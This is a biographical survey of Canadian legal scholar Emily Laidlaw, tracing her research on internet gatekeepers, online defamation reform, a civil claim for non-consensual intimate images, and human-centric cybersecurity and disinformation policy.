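# Emily Laidlaw: career and work of a Canadian technology law scholar

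## Legal training and academic work in Britain, to 2014

Emily Laidlaw is a Canadian legal scholar who studies technology regulation, cybersecurity and human rights. She is Professor of Law at the University of Calgary, where she holds the Canada Research Chair in Cybersecurity Law. Her early research in Britain examined the power of internet companies over what people can say and find online.

### Education and early posts

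Laidlaw earned a BA in communications from Linfield University in 1998 and a JD, the usual Canadian law degree, from the University of Saskatchewan in 2002. She then worked as a litigator in Canada for several years, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Emily B. Laidlaw (Dr)*. She completed a master's degree in law (LLM) at the London School of Economics in 2007 and a PhD there in 2012.

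Her first academic post was a lectureship at the University of East Anglia Law School, which she held until she moved to Calgary in 2014. Her biographies give no starting date. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Emily Laidlaw* (2021) gives a single span, 2006 to 2014, for both London degrees and the lectureship. An article of October 2010 still lists the London School of Economics as her address, so the post probably began after that.

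The biographies also describe the job differently. The Council calls it "Assistant Professor (lecturer)", the International Institute of Communications calls it a "tenure-track lectureship", and the University of Calgary's *Dr. Emily Laidlaw* calls it her "first professorship". The difference is mostly in wording, since a British lecturer is roughly equivalent to a North American assistant professor. The University of Ottawa's *Emily Laidlaw* puts her time in Britain at nearly a decade, though the Council's dates make it about eight years.

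### Private companies and the right to speak

To read or publish anything online, people have to go through companies such as internet providers, search engines, social networks and web hosts. Lawyers call these companies intermediaries because they carry, host or find what other people publish. Human rights law, however, mainly binds states. A government that blocks a lawful website may have to justify itself in court, while a search engine that drops the same site from its results usually does not. In her doctoral thesis, *Internet Gatekeepers, Human Rights and Corporate Social Responsibilities*, Laidlaw (2012) described the result as a split between free speech as a legal concept and free speech as people experience it.

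Intermediary liability rules cover part of that gap by determining when an intermediary is legally responsible for what its users publish. American law shields intermediaries broadly. The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive gives hosts a more conditional protection, which they can lose if they leave unlawful material up after a complaint. In Laidlaw's view, both systems encourage companies to police speech privately, under rules that users often cannot see. Corporate social responsibility covers the rest of the gap. It consists of duties beyond legal requirements that companies accept or are expected to accept, typically through codes of conduct and industry watchdogs. Nearly all of Laidlaw's writing in Britain concerned whether such voluntary arrangements could protect speech.

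Laidlaw's research began with search engines. In the article *Private Power, Public Interest*, published online in October 2008 and in print in 2009, Laidlaw (2008) argued that search engines owed the public some account of how they ranked websites. Google handled 52.7 per cent of searches in June 2007. One study she cited found that about 81 per cent of users looked at the first page of results and only 13 per cent at the second, so few users would see a low-ranked site. Google's method also counted links to a page as votes for its importance, which favoured sites that were already large and well established.

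Two American lawsuits showed how little the owner of a demoted site could do. Search King ran a network that placed clients' advertisements on highly ranked sites to raise the clients' own rankings. In 2002 its score on PageRank, Google's ten-point measure of a page's importance, fell from 8 to 4, and its advertising network lost its ranking completely. The court held that a ranking was an opinion, protected by the free speech clause of the US constitution. KinderStart, a website about small children that alleged it had lost 70 per cent of its traffic in 2005, also failed in court. Laidlaw argued that no owner could prove unfair treatment while the algorithm remained a trade secret and Google gave no reasons for its manual changes. She did not claim that either company deserved to win. People who found a defamatory page at the top of the results for their name could complain only to the page's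 owner.

She wanted search engines to provide relevant and unbiased results, some transparency, and respect for users' dignity, with an independent body to hear complaints. She would have made companies disclose manual changes but not their full algorithms, since publishing those would help people game the rankings and might discourage innovation. She also rejected a duty to remove results on complaint, because it would lead to too much censorship. She preferred to model the complaints body on the Press Complaints Commission, which was funded by the British newspaper industry and had no statutory powers, rather than on Ofcom, the statutory broadcasting regulator. She still thought then that self-regulation could work, but by 2012 she doubted it even for newspapers, citing the Commission's initial failure to take seriously the phone-hacking claims against the *News of the World*.

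### Who counts as a gatekeeper

If some intermediaries owe the public more than others do, there has to be a way to tell them apart. Older legal theory was little help because it treated a gatekeeper as a third party well placed to stop someone else's misconduct, as an auditor can stop a client's fraud. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) shifted attention to the people gatekeepers affect and to their rights of expression, association and privacy.

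Her test has two conditions. The first, from the information scholar Karine Barzilai-Nahon, is that someone controls information as it passes through a gate, for instance by selecting, channelling or deleting it. Almost anyone who runs a website meets this condition. The second is that this control affects people's ability to take part in democratic life. To assess this, Laidlaw considers the democratic significance of the information and whether the space resembles a public forum, either because it reaches many people or because its structure lets them answer one another. Only those who meet both conditions are what she calls "Internet information gatekeepers", with human rights responsibilities. Her own family blog did not qualify because, although she controlled its content, few people read it and nothing on it mattered to public life.

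Laidlaw uses "democratic life" broadly in this scheme, borrowing the American scholar Jack Balkin's idea of a democratic culture, in which people help make the ideas and meanings they live by as well as debate politics. A message board for cancer patients can therefore be part of democratic life, and its operator's power to delete members becomes a matter of rights.

Gatekeepers then fall into three tiers, with heavier responsibilities towards the top:

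- **Macro-gatekeepers** are those that users cannot practically avoid, such as internet providers and the major search engines. Laidlaw expected mobile phone companies to join them.
- **Authority gatekeepers** have heavy traffic and real cultural influence, but people can use the internet without them. Wikipedia and Facebook were her examples.
- **Micro-gatekeepers** are smaller sites that still matter to public discussion. A popular music blog could qualify, depending on its readership and how it let readers take part.

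A site can move between tiers. In her view, the *Huffington Post* had risen from the bottom tier to the middle as its readership grew. She admitted that the lowest tier had unclear boundaries, but defended the sliding scale, arguing that a strict definition would artificially exclude some companies. The article also did not specify what a gatekeeper at each level would have to do, which limits its use as a guide for regulators.

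### The Internet Watch Foundation

Laidlaw's most detailed case study was of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets most of its revenue from the internet industry. The IWF compiles a secret list of web addresses that carry child sexual abuse images, and its member companies block them. In 2008 it listed a Wikipedia page about the rock band Scorpions because of an image on it. As a side effect, the block stopped anonymous British users from editing Wikipedia. The IWF rejected Wikipedia's appeal but removed the page from the list after its board met.

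Laidlaw (2012), in *The responsibilities of free speech regulators*, examined the IWF's governance documents and the human rights law that might apply to it. The legal reasoning, which her thesis sets out at length, begins with the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires British public authorities to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act also covers private bodies that perform public functions. Laidlaw argued that the IWF did so because government threats of legislation had led to its creation, ministers continued to steer it, and it did work that the state would otherwise have to do.

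If the IWF was public, as Laidlaw argued, it had to satisfy Article 10 of the Convention, which requires a restriction on expression to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate method. If it was private, she argued, the state might still have a duty to protect expression from it. If no legal duty applied to anyone, she would judge the IWF as a voluntary scheme, using the criteria of John Ruggie, the United Nations' special representative on business and human rights, who expected companies to check their own effect on rights and to offer a fair and open way to complain.

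The IWF easily passed on its aim, which Laidlaw called laudable, but failed on nearly everything else. Statutes defined the illegal images, but she found nothing in the law or in the IWF's own rules to prevent arbitrary use of the power to block. Website owners were not necessarily told that their sites were on the list, and some users saw only an error page. Someone who discovered a block could complain but took no part in the appeal that followed, and the police made the final decision. The annual reports she reviewed, from 2006 onwards, never discussed human rights. When she asked the IWF for copies of four reviews of its role and governance, it said it could not send them, and freedom of information law did not cover the organisation.

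Laidlaw's claim that the IWF was a public authority is the weakest part of her argument. No court had ruled on the question, and in the leading case the House of Lords had held, by three to two, that a private care home looking after residents for a local council was not performing a public function. The IWF had no statutory basis and received very little government money (£14,502 from the Home Office in 2006). Laidlaw conceded that it might not qualify on a narrow reading. Her criticisms of its secrecy and appeals process are stronger because they do not depend on this claim.

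The IWF's chair at the time, Peter Robbins, denied that it was a censor and said it dealt with illegal content. His defence has some merit. *Informal Censorship*, by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, accepts that the material is relatively easy to identify and usually uncontroversial to block, but objects, as Laidlaw did, to unexplained blocks. The judgments become much harder once such a body takes on other kinds of content, a risk she had also raised. Lord Macdonald, a former public prosecutor, later carried out the kind of review she had found missing, in *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*. Iptegrity's *Adult content takedowns need judicial ruling, says former public prosecutor* describes his concern about a private, industry-funded body with no in-house legal expertise making decisions on privacy and free expression.

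### The book and its proposal for a commission

Laidlaw (2015) turned her doctoral thesis into *Regulating speech in cyberspace*, which Cambridge University Press published a year after she moved to Calgary. The six chapters listed for the 2017 paperback closely follow those of the thesis, with internet providers and search engines as the two case studies. In *New Book*, a notice for a media law blog, Laidlaw (2015) described the starting point: governments find it hard to control information that crosses borders instantly, while the companies that control its flow grow more powerful.

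Laidlaw made her clearest case against relying on voluntary corporate responsibility in her thesis. A company's commitment can weaken whenever its management changes, and voluntary codes tend to attract firms that already agree with them. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had backed the Global Network Initiative, a code on free expression and privacy, but no other company joined in the three years after its launch, and the code did not cover search rankings. Unlike a polluting factory, which has to limit harm it causes itself, an intermediary has to judge other people's speech, often weighing competing rights. Laidlaw thought companies could not work out how to do this without government guidance. Users who lost out also had no adequate remedy.

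The more formal a voluntary scheme became, the more likely a court was to treat it as a public authority, so companies that feared this had a reason to keep their commitments vague.

Laidlaw wanted to keep voluntary effort alongside legislation. She thought law alone was too blunt for disputes about speech, and she wanted companies to help define their duties. She proposed a government-led Digital Rights Commission for the United Kingdom, with three layers of work. At the top, it would educate the public and companies and carry out research. In the middle, it would help companies with policies, assessment tools and audits. At the base, which would have most of the legal force, it would set rules and decide complaints. She cited the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, as a precedent.

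She answered the objection that such duties would disrupt the market by saying that disruption was the purpose, provided the duties were narrow and fell on companies central to public debate. She was more concerned that one set of interests might capture the commission, and asked that government define its powers clearly and narrowly. She left the question of funding to others, which was a real gap when the government was planning to scrap 192 public bodies and had not taken up an earlier proposal for a general commission on business and human rights.

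Stanley (2017) reviewed the book for the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* in *Regulating Speech in Cyberspace*, calling it daring and praising how it joined law to communication theory. The review's abstract contains no objection to the proposed model. Its main praise is for the opening discussion of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, and for Laidlaw's explanation of why dry regulatory detail matters for "deliberative" democracy. This emphasis is a little odd because, in her thesis, Laidlaw found Habermas's deliberative model too narrow for the internet and chose Balkin's idea of democratic culture instead.

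## Calgary and law reform on defamation and intimate images, 2014 to 2020

Laidlaw joined the law faculty at the University of Calgary in 2014 and was an associate professor by 2017. She has taught internet law, media law, human rights, intellectual property, privacy and cybersecurity, and torts, the private wrongs for which one person can sue another. A biography dated September 2021 by the Council of Canadian Academies also lists her as ethics advisor to the members of Calgary's city council. It gives no dates for the post, and her current university profile does not mention it.

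Her research became more practical in Calgary. In Britain she had worked out which companies counted as gatekeepers and what they owed the public. From 2017 she wrote proposals detailed enough for a legislature to adopt, often at the request of a law reform body. Her main collaborator was Hilary Young, a law professor at the University of New Brunswick.

### Who publishes a defamatory post?

Defamation law protects reputation against false statements. A claimant has to show that the defendant "published" the words, which in law means little more than conveying them to someone else. Courts have read the term so widely that an illiterate worker at a printing press once counted as a publisher of what he helped to print. Failing to remove a statement can also count as publishing it. In *Byrne v Deane*, a 1937 English case, a golf club left a defamatory notice on its bulletin board, and the court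 treated the club as a publisher. A social network that leaves a post up after a complaint is in much the same position.

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, commissioned a paper on the problem. In *Internet Intermediary Liability in Defamation*, Laidlaw and Young (2017) found that Canada had no statute on the issue and that the case law was confused. An intermediary that received a complaint could not easily tell whether it was liable, so its cheapest course was to delete the post, whether or not it was true. One company representative they interviewed called it "a terrible idea" for his firm to judge defamation claims. They also relied on a review by the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who found evidence that intermediaries remove too much. That evidence is indirect, because none of the studies she reviewed dealt with defamation.

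The broad American immunity removes that incentive to delete, but it also lets a website owner knowingly leave a defamatory post up, so the injured person is left to pursue an author who may be anonymous. Brazil makes most intermediaries liable only if they disobey a court order. Laidlaw and Young liked that model in theory but feared it would overwhelm the courts with small disputes and shut out people who could not afford to apply.

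Laidlaw and Young proposed separating liability for a post from the duty to deal with complaints about it. Only someone who deliberately conveyed specific words would be a publisher, so an intermediary would not become one by leaving a post up, even after a complaint. It would instead have to follow a set procedure or risk a fine. They based this procedure on the notice-and-notice system in Canada's Copyright Act, under which an internet provider forwards a copyright owner's complaint to the customer concerned and owes $5,000 to $10,000 if it fails to do so. They added removal in limited circumstances and called the result notice-and-notice-plus.

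### The procedure, step by step

1. The complainant sends the intermediary a notice that identifies the post, explains why it is defamatory and says what the complainant wants, such as removal or an apology. The notice must include contact details and a declaration of good faith, and it may not demand a settlement.
2. The intermediary forwards the notice to the author. It may charge a small fee, and it may refuse notices that are incomplete, sent in bulk or implausible.
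3. The author has a short time to respond, such as one or two days.
4. If the author disputes the complaint, the post stays up. The complainant then needs a court order to have it removed.
5. If the author stays silent, or the intermediary cannot identify the author, the intermediary removes the post. An author who missed the deadline can ask to have it put back.
6. If the intermediary fails to follow the rules, the complainant can ask a court to fine it. Laidlaw and Young suggested no amount, but they wanted courts to consider how responsibly the company handled complaints in general.

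Suppose a customer falsely claims in an online review that she found mouse droppings in a bakery's bread. The baker sends the review site a notice saying the claim is false, and the site forwards it to her without investigating. If she replies the next day that she stands by her story, the review stays up and the baker has to decide whether to sue her. If she ignores the notice, the site takes down only that review. If the site ignores the baker's notice, he can ask a court to fine it, but he cannot recover his lost sales from it.

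Nobody at the review site considers whether there were mice. This spares the site from acting as a judge, but a false review stays online if its writer replies, and an honest one comes down for a time if its writer misses an email. Because the site can refuse implausible notices, it also still does a little of the judging that Laidlaw and Young wanted to remove.

The rules would not apply to companies that only provide internet access. Search engines would not have to forward complaints, but they would have to remove a result once they learned that the original page was gone.

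### What the Commission adopted

Sue Gratton, who led the Commission's project, credited the takedown remedy to Laidlaw and Young in a set of slides, *Defamation Law in the Internet Age* (2019). The final report, published under the same title, followed in March 2020. Its executive summary, by Gratton (2020), lists 39 recommendations, including the narrow definition of a publisher, the duty to forward complaints, a two-day deadline and removal if the author does not reply. Laidlaw and Young both sat on the project's advisory committee. Young later wrote in the legal news service Law360 Canada that the proposal "is based on work by professor Emily Laidlaw and me".

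The Commission changed several details. It barred platforms from assessing the merits of any complaint and let authors keep a post up by disagreeing, without giving reasons. Platforms that broke the rules would pay the complainant statutory damages, meant as a penalty rather than compensation for a damaged reputation. Authors could claim damages from anyone whose bad-faith notice had led to a removal. Search engines would have no duties under the scheme, but courts could still order them to remove results. The Commission called its version "notice and takedown", which is confusing because that is the usual name for the European system Laidlaw and Young had rejected.

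In an interview with Paul Russell for LegalMatters Canada, Toronto lawyer Howard Winkler called the Commission's proposals mostly sound. He objected that platforms would escape liability even after they knew about a defamatory post, and that an anonymous author could defeat the procedure just by replying. LegalMatters Canada also reported his alternative, which would make a platform liable once it had notice but give it a complete defence if it followed the takedown rules. This would put more pressure on platforms than a fine of unknown size, but it might also revive the original problem, since a company unsure whether it had followed every rule would again be safest deleting the post.

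His point about anonymous authors is harder to answer. Young conceded in her article that the procedure works only when the author is unwilling to respond. The Commission would have made platforms keep records that identify authors, but a complainant would still have had to ask a court to order the release of those records. Laidlaw and Young also acknowledged that American companies pose a difficulty, because a United States statute, the SPEECH Act, limits the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments there.

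The Commission can only advise. The Ontario government was free to adopt, weaken or ignore its recommendations, as the law firm Gowling WLG pointed out in *LCO recommends new regime for online defamation*. Meanwhile, courts have continued to consider when intermediaries are liable for defamatory content. Mondaq's *A Crack in Crookes* describes a Quebec appeal ruling, *AB v Google*, that does not bind courts outside the province but may encourage claimants elsewhere to argue that intermediaries are liable if they know of clearly defamatory content and fail to act.

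In 2019 Laidlaw wrote *Mapping Current and Emerging Models of Intermediary Liability* for the Broadcasting and Telecommunications Review Panel, which was reviewing Canada's communications laws for the federal government. Oxford University Press published her chapter on notice-and-notice-plus in a 2020 collection and her chapter on the difficulty of designing intermediary liability laws in 2023.

### A tribunal for online disputes

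When an author does reply, notice-and-notice-plus leaves both sides to resolve the dispute in the ordinary courts, which are slow and expensive. Laidlaw (2017) had examined that problem in a separate paper for the Commission, *Are We Asking Too Much from Defamation Law?* It began with *Pritchard v Van Nes*, a British Columbia case about a woman whose Facebook post implied that her neighbour, a school music teacher, was a paedophile. Thirty-six of her more than 2,000 Facebook friends added comments, and one emailed the post to the teacher's principal. By the time the court ruled, the teacher had withdrawn from his community and lost his love of the job. The court held the woman liable for her friends' defamatory comments as well as her own, a conclusion Laidlaw doubted.

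Laidlaw argued that a person in his position needs more than a right to sue. Borrowing from a British advisory group, she defined access to justice as help with avoiding, containing and resolving disputes. She recommended easier access to the courts, incentives for companies to manage their own platforms and a new online tribunal for defamation. In a later article, she and Young compared such a tribunal to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles some civil disputes online, and suggested that it could also deal with other online harms.

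The Commission recommended only that Ontario "explore" online dispute resolution, partly because of the cost and partly because future regulation of platforms might make a government tribunal unnecessary. Laidlaw published her own version as *Re-Imagining Resolution of Online Defamation Disputes* in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*.

Public shaming can do similar damage without any false statement, in which case defamation law is little help. Laidlaw treated shaming as a privacy issue in *Online Shaming and the Right to Privacy*, a 2017 article in the journal *Laws*.

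### A civil claim for intimate images

Laidlaw and Young also worked together on the sharing of sexual images without the consent of the person shown. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes to make provincial laws more consistent, asked them whether victims needed a new civil claim. They presented a discussion paper in 2018. According to BarTalk's *Human Sexuality & the Law* (2020), they argued that a single set of rules would suit a borderless internet, discourage claimants from seeking out the most favourable court and be easier for intermediaries to follow.

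Sharing such images was already a crime, and five provinces already had civil claims of their own. In an article published in 2020, Laidlaw and Young, in *Creating a Revenge Porn Tort for Canada*, explained why victims still lacked a quick remedy:

- Copyright usually belongs to whoever took the picture, so it rarely helps unless the victim took it herself.
- A claim for the intentional infliction of nervous shock requires a provable psychological injury.
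- A claim for breach of confidence usually brings damages only for economic loss.
- Privacy claims require courts to balance competing interests and are hard to bring without a lawyer.
- The five provincial statutes differed, and most seemed to turn on whether the defendant knew that the victim had not consented, or was reckless about it.

Asking a platform to remove the image was often the fastest route, and it was free. But the decision covered only that platform, and users generally had little or no right of appeal. Google would probably refuse if the victim had agreed to the posting and later changed her mind.

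Laidlaw and Young proposed two claims. In the fast-track claim, the victim would have to prove only that the defendant distributed an intimate image of her, not harm, fault or lack of consent. The defendant could answer that the victim had consented, that distribution was in the public interest or that it served a listed purpose such as reporting a crime. The court could declare the distribution unlawful, order the defendant to remove the image and award nominal damages. A victim could withdraw her consent, which would make any further distribution wrongful.

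A victim who wanted compensation would bring the second, more traditional claim. She would prove the same facts, but the defendant could also avoid liability by showing that he had not meant to distribute the image or had not known what it showed. She would need evidence of harm to win more than a nominal sum. She could use the fast track first and still sue for damages later.

Both claims would cover threats to distribute an image, and images in which nobody else could recognise the victim. They would also cover near-nude pictures taken or shared in private and realistic altered images, including deepfakes, but not most drawings and paintings.

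The fast-track claim would exclude intermediaries as defendants. Laidlaw and Young expected the victim to send the court's order to the platform, which would usually take the image down. They based this partly on conversations with lawyers, who told them that companies such as Google and Facebook resist findings of liability against themselves but obey orders that follow a finding against someone else. They admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, and much of the fast track's value depends on its being right. They also proposed that superior courts hear fast-track cases, because small claims courts cannot order anyone to remove an image. They hoped public guides to the process would keep the cost down.

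### From proposal to statute

The conference's working group, which included both professors, presented a draft statute in August 2020, and the conference adopted its Uniform Non-consensual Disclosure of Intimate Images Act at the end of that year. Law360 Canada's *B.C. seeking public input in developing provincial response to 'revenge porn'* describes the same two claims that Laidlaw and Young had recommended, a fast track for removal and a traditional route to damages. Their part in the model statute is therefore clear, but others also worked on it. The Law Commission of Ontario reports that Gratton helped draft it. The stronger statement that the Act was "based in large part" on Laidlaw and Young's proposal comes from their employers, in the University of Calgary's *Professor contributes to Non-consensual Disclosure of Intimate Images tort* (2021) and a matching notice from the University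 of New Brunswick.

A uniform act has no legal force until a province passes all or part of it. The Law Commission of Ontario says that Prince Edward Island has adopted this one, which would mean the proposal entered provincial law indirectly. The women's legal advocacy group LEAF also drew on the model in its *Submission on Nova Scotia's review of the Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act* (2022).

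The link to British Columbia is weaker. In *B.C. legislation on non-consensual distribution of intimate images 'long overdue', lawyer says*, Burns (2023) reported on a bill that combined a quick process before the Civil Resolution Tribunal with a civil action for damages. Laidlaw and Young had thought a tribunal ideal for these cases but too costly to recommend to every province. The bill resembles their plan, but that does not show that its drafters used it.

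The court decisions of the time do not establish any influence either. The Ontario Bar Association's *Got a Secret, Can You Keep It* notes that courts in Alberta and Nova Scotia recognised a related claim, for making private facts public, in 2021. An Ontario judge had already accepted that claim in an intimate images case in 2016, two years before Laidlaw and Young took their proposal to the conference, though the court later set that judgment aside.

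## The Canada Research Chair and cybersecurity research, from 2021

Laidlaw's law reform work in Calgary dealt with people harmed by false statements and intimate images. Since 2021 she has argued that such harm is also a cybersecurity problem, in a field that usually deals with hacked networks and stolen data. She has done this work as a Canada Research Chair, a post that the federal government funds to help universities attract and keep researchers.

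Each university receives an allocation of chairs and nominates a researcher for each one. Trinity Western University's *Canada Research Chairs* explains that three outside experts assess each nomination. The Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair* describes two tiers. Tier 1 is for researchers whose peers consider them world leaders, and brings the university $200,000 a year for seven years. Tier 2 is for "exceptional emerging researchers" and brings $100,000 a year for five years, plus a research stipend of $20,000 a year in the first term. A university can renew either kind of chair once.

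Laidlaw received her Tier 2 chair in December 2020, according to Mengullo (2021), in *Canada Research Chairs Program welcomed several new appointees from UofC*. She was the first person in Calgary's law faculty to hold a Canada Research Chair. She told Mengullo that it would let her take on projects she would otherwise lack the time or money for, and that she hoped to involve students in public outreach.

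The University of Calgary's *Let’s change the way we think about cybersecurity, legal expert says* (2021) set out her research plans that February. Laidlaw thought cybersecurity law was "in disarray" and planned first to compare models of regulation to see what worked. She would then propose reforms on the right to one's own image or story, the legal duties of platforms and data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), and ways to resolve disputes. She was already using the phrase "Security of Self" for the connection between cybersecurity and abuse.

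Neither account gives the exact start date. Under the Canada Research Chairs Program's rules, a term can begin no earlier than the month in which the university learns of the award, and a renewed term must follow the first without a gap. Laidlaw's first five years would therefore have ended around the end of 2025 or early in 2026. Her University of Calgary profile, which lists her courses for autumn 2026, still names her as chairholder, so she is probably in a second term, though the profile does not mention a renewal. Under the limit in the program's *Renew a Chair*, a second term would be her last in Tier 2.

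She also became a full professor, probably in late 2025 or early 2026. Laidlaw (2024) gave her rank as associate professor in an October 2024 statement to a federal inquiry. The University of Ottawa's *The Security of Self*, a notice about a book she published in late 2025, gives the same rank, although universities often reuse old biographies. Calgary's profile listed her as Professor by 30 March 2026. Other organisations, including the Canadian Internet Society, have kept the old title on their websites.

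### Protecting people as well as networks

Laidlaw developed "Security of Self" with Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society. In June 2023 they held a workshop at Concordia University for researchers from several disciplines and then edited a collection of essays from it. Laidlaw's only chapter in the collection is the introduction, which she wrote with Martin-Bariteau.

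In *The Security of Self*, Laidlaw and Martin-Bariteau (2025) begin with the lack of an agreed definition of cybersecurity, citing a count of more than four hundred. The traditional definition concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, which means keeping it secret, unaltered and accessible to those who need it. ISO/IEC 27032, an international standard, defined the field in those terms until 2023. The revised version also covers safeguarding people and society, but the editors think the practical standard of care still centres on information.

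According to Laidlaw and Martin-Bariteau, governments treat cybersecurity as national security and tend to see people as threats or victims, while companies treat it as a legal and financial risk and see protecting users as a cost of compliance. Human-centric cybersecurity instead means judging security by how well it protects people and their rights, as well as networks and states. They adapted this approach from the political scientist Ron Deibert, who had based it on international human rights law in 2018. Their version has three aims: to protect people from threats to their security and rights, to understand how people behave and protect the vulnerable, and to enable people to exercise their rights.

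Sextortion, or blackmail over sexual images, illustrates the difference. The editors borrow a comparison from the American writer Benjamin Wittes: a criminal who hacks a teenager's camera uses the same kind of attack as one who steals a company's financial data. Yet people usually describe the first as online abuse and only the second as a cybersecurity problem. If both are security problems, it makes sense to ask why manufacturers leave cameras uncovered by default, and what protection companies should build in for children.

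The book's first chapter, by Jane Bailey, Jacquelyn Burkell and Kristen Thomasen, applies this thinking to Amazon Ring, a doorbell camera that sends video to its owner's phone. Hackers have broken into Ring's child monitors. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that a Ring employee had viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 female customers, some made in bedrooms and bathrooms. Conventional security measures, such as better passwords and tighter limits on staff access, could reduce both dangers.

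They would do little about an abusive partner who controls the account. Ring and its partner organisations in the United States gave free cameras to survivors of domestic violence, but an abuser with access can use the same camera to watch who enters and leaves the home. The system is then working as designed, and nobody has broken into it. Bailey, Burkell and Thomasen therefore want designers to plan for domestic abuse from the start instead of treating it as a rare exception. They also want limits on companies' use of the recordings and on the state's access to them. They give no figures on how often partners misuse Ring.

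The editors extend the idea much further, to disinformation, tracking devices, and apps that use notifications and endless scrolling to hold people's attention. They keep the word "cybersecurity" partly because it attracts political attention. But a legislature cannot tell from such a broad concept who should do what, and the editors acknowledge that researchers have not yet agreed on a framework.

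Jonathon Penney, one of Laidlaw and Martin-Bariteau's contributors, also doubted that a rights-based version would work as policy. In his chapter on disinformation, he warned that competing rights claims could lead to deadlock and recommended a duty of care or consumer protection law instead. In practice, Laidlaw has supported a similar approach, a legal duty on platforms to reduce the risk of harm.

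### Privacy and connected devices

In "Technology Mindfulness and the Future of the Tort of Privacy", an article in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, Laidlaw also asked how explicitly the legal test should address the technology involved when one person sues another for invading their privacy. In her view, technology and social institutions shape each other, and together they determine how people enjoy privacy and how others invade it, according to the University of Calgary's *Professor to publish article in Osgoode Hall Law Journal* (2023). She wanted courts to build that understanding into the test.

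National Magazine's *The future of the tort of privacy* describes the abuse at issue. In one criminal case, a teacher used a camera hidden in a pen to film the breasts of high school girls. Some people use internet-connected devices to lock an ex-partner's doors, switch the lights on and off or turn up the heating. In these domestic cases nobody has to enter the home or reveal a secret, so a judge who looked only for those things could miss the harm. Asking what the devices allowed the ex-partner to do would show the judge that the victim had lost control of her own home. But a test written around current devices may not suit later ones.

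In 2021 Laidlaw wrote *Privacy and Cybersecurity in Digital Trade* for Global Affairs Canada, the federal department for foreign affairs and trade. It covers the challenge of data that crosses borders. Trade law also affects the rules on intermediaries that she had studied earlier. In 2024 she pointed out that a provision of the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico makes the future of Canada's rules on platforms and defamation uncertain.

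### Social media and the convoy protests

In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 measures, many of them in trucks, took over downtown Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. The federal government invoked the Emergencies Act, which gives it temporary special powers and requires a public inquiry afterwards. The inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission under Commissioner Paul Rouleau, heard from 76 witnesses and 50 experts and examined more than 85,000 documents, according to Librarianship.ca's *Highlights from the Report of the Public Inquiry* (2023). Rouleau concluded that the government had met the high threshold for using the Act, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*.

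The Public Order Emergency Commission, whose mandate included the effect of false information online, lists Laidlaw's paper on the subject as one of 17 it commissioned. She wrote about misinformation, which people spread because they believe it; disinformation, which they spread knowing it to be false; and "mal-information", broadly meaning genuine information used to cause harm. She examined separately the laws that apply to people who spread such material and the responsibilities of social media companies.

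Laidlaw called social media the protest's "central nervous system", though she made no factual findings about the protest. Evidence at the hearings supports her description of how people organised it. The organisers communicated mainly through TikTok and Facebook, and many had never met in person, according to CTV News' *Social media tools were key to 'Freedom Convoy' protest, expert tells inquiry*. Supporters also raised money online.

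It is less clear whether false information led people to join. Alford (2023) objected that cabinet had written this assumption into the mandate before the inquiry heard any evidence, and that witnesses described practical and political grievances. Laidlaw's paper cannot settle that dispute because she did not try to measure the influence of false claims.

At an expert panel in November 2022, she told the inquiry that most disinformation was "lawful but awful". A law against such expression, she said, would probably not survive a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court of Canada had already struck down the crime of spreading false news in the early 1990s. Narrower offences, such as fraud and hate propaganda, remain valid, but enforcing them requires identifying whoever is responsible, which is often difficult online.

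Her views on the companies are clearest in her October 2024 statement for the federal inquiry into foreign interference, which she wrote with references to the convoy paper for more detail. She writes that platforms make more money the longer people stay, so they design recommendations, alerts and endless scrolling to hold attention. Those features also help falsehoods spread. For example, someone can post a false claim on a fringe site and copy it to Instagram, where people who believe it pass it on. She also writes that Canada has mostly left the companies to govern themselves, and that regulators, courts and researchers know too little about their data practices to hold them to account.

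Laidlaw therefore argued that the law should address the design and business model of platforms, not individual lawful posts. She wanted companies to assess the risks their services create and to publish plans for reducing them. On a similar basis, she argued in a 2023 article that any law on intermediary liability must take account of intermediaries' power as gatekeepers, according to the University of Calgary (2023).

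Laidlaw did not want Parliament to add disinformation as a category to the online harms bill then before it, because a broad provision could restrict harmful but lawful speech. She suggested, as one option, that a public body develop a code of practice with the industry, without using a regulator's stronger enforcement powers. The European Union has had such a code since 2018, but the largest platforms there now also have a legal duty to reduce risks to elections, and following the code is one way to show that they are doing so. Without a similar duty, a Canadian code would depend on companies' willingness to cooperate, which Laidlaw had found unreliable in her doctoral thesis. Her proposal would keep the government further away from decisions about lawful speech, at the risk that companies would not cooperate.

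Rouleau's recommendations were even more cautious. He asked governments to keep studying the effects of social media, including misinformation, while preserving freedom of expression. He also asked the federal government to examine whether one of its agencies should monitor social media, with safeguards for privacy.

### Fellowships, boards and legal practice

Laidlaw is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In 2024 she wrote a policy brief for the centre, *Technology-Facilitated Mind Hacking*, on how technology can interfere with people's thoughts. She asked whether Canadians have a legal right to freedom of thought that protects them from technology companies. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees freedom of thought, but it binds governments, not private companies, the same gap that had concerned her in Britain. She found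 the law unsettled and thought this uncertainty made the right difficult to use.

In September 2021 the Council of Canadian Academies, which convenes experts to assess evidence for governments, appointed her to its panel on public safety in the digital age. Public Safety Canada had asked how to reduce risks to the public while respecting human rights and privacy, according to the University of Calgary's *Professor appointed to public safety panel* (2021). The panel published its report, *Vulnerable Connections*, in March 2023. Laidlaw and Martin-Bariteau cite its finding that victims often do not report online crime, especially when they feel ashamed or belong to marginalised communities that no longer trust the state to protect them. Two chapters of their book examine what some fraud victims do instead, such as warning others in online forums and exposing the people who cheated them.

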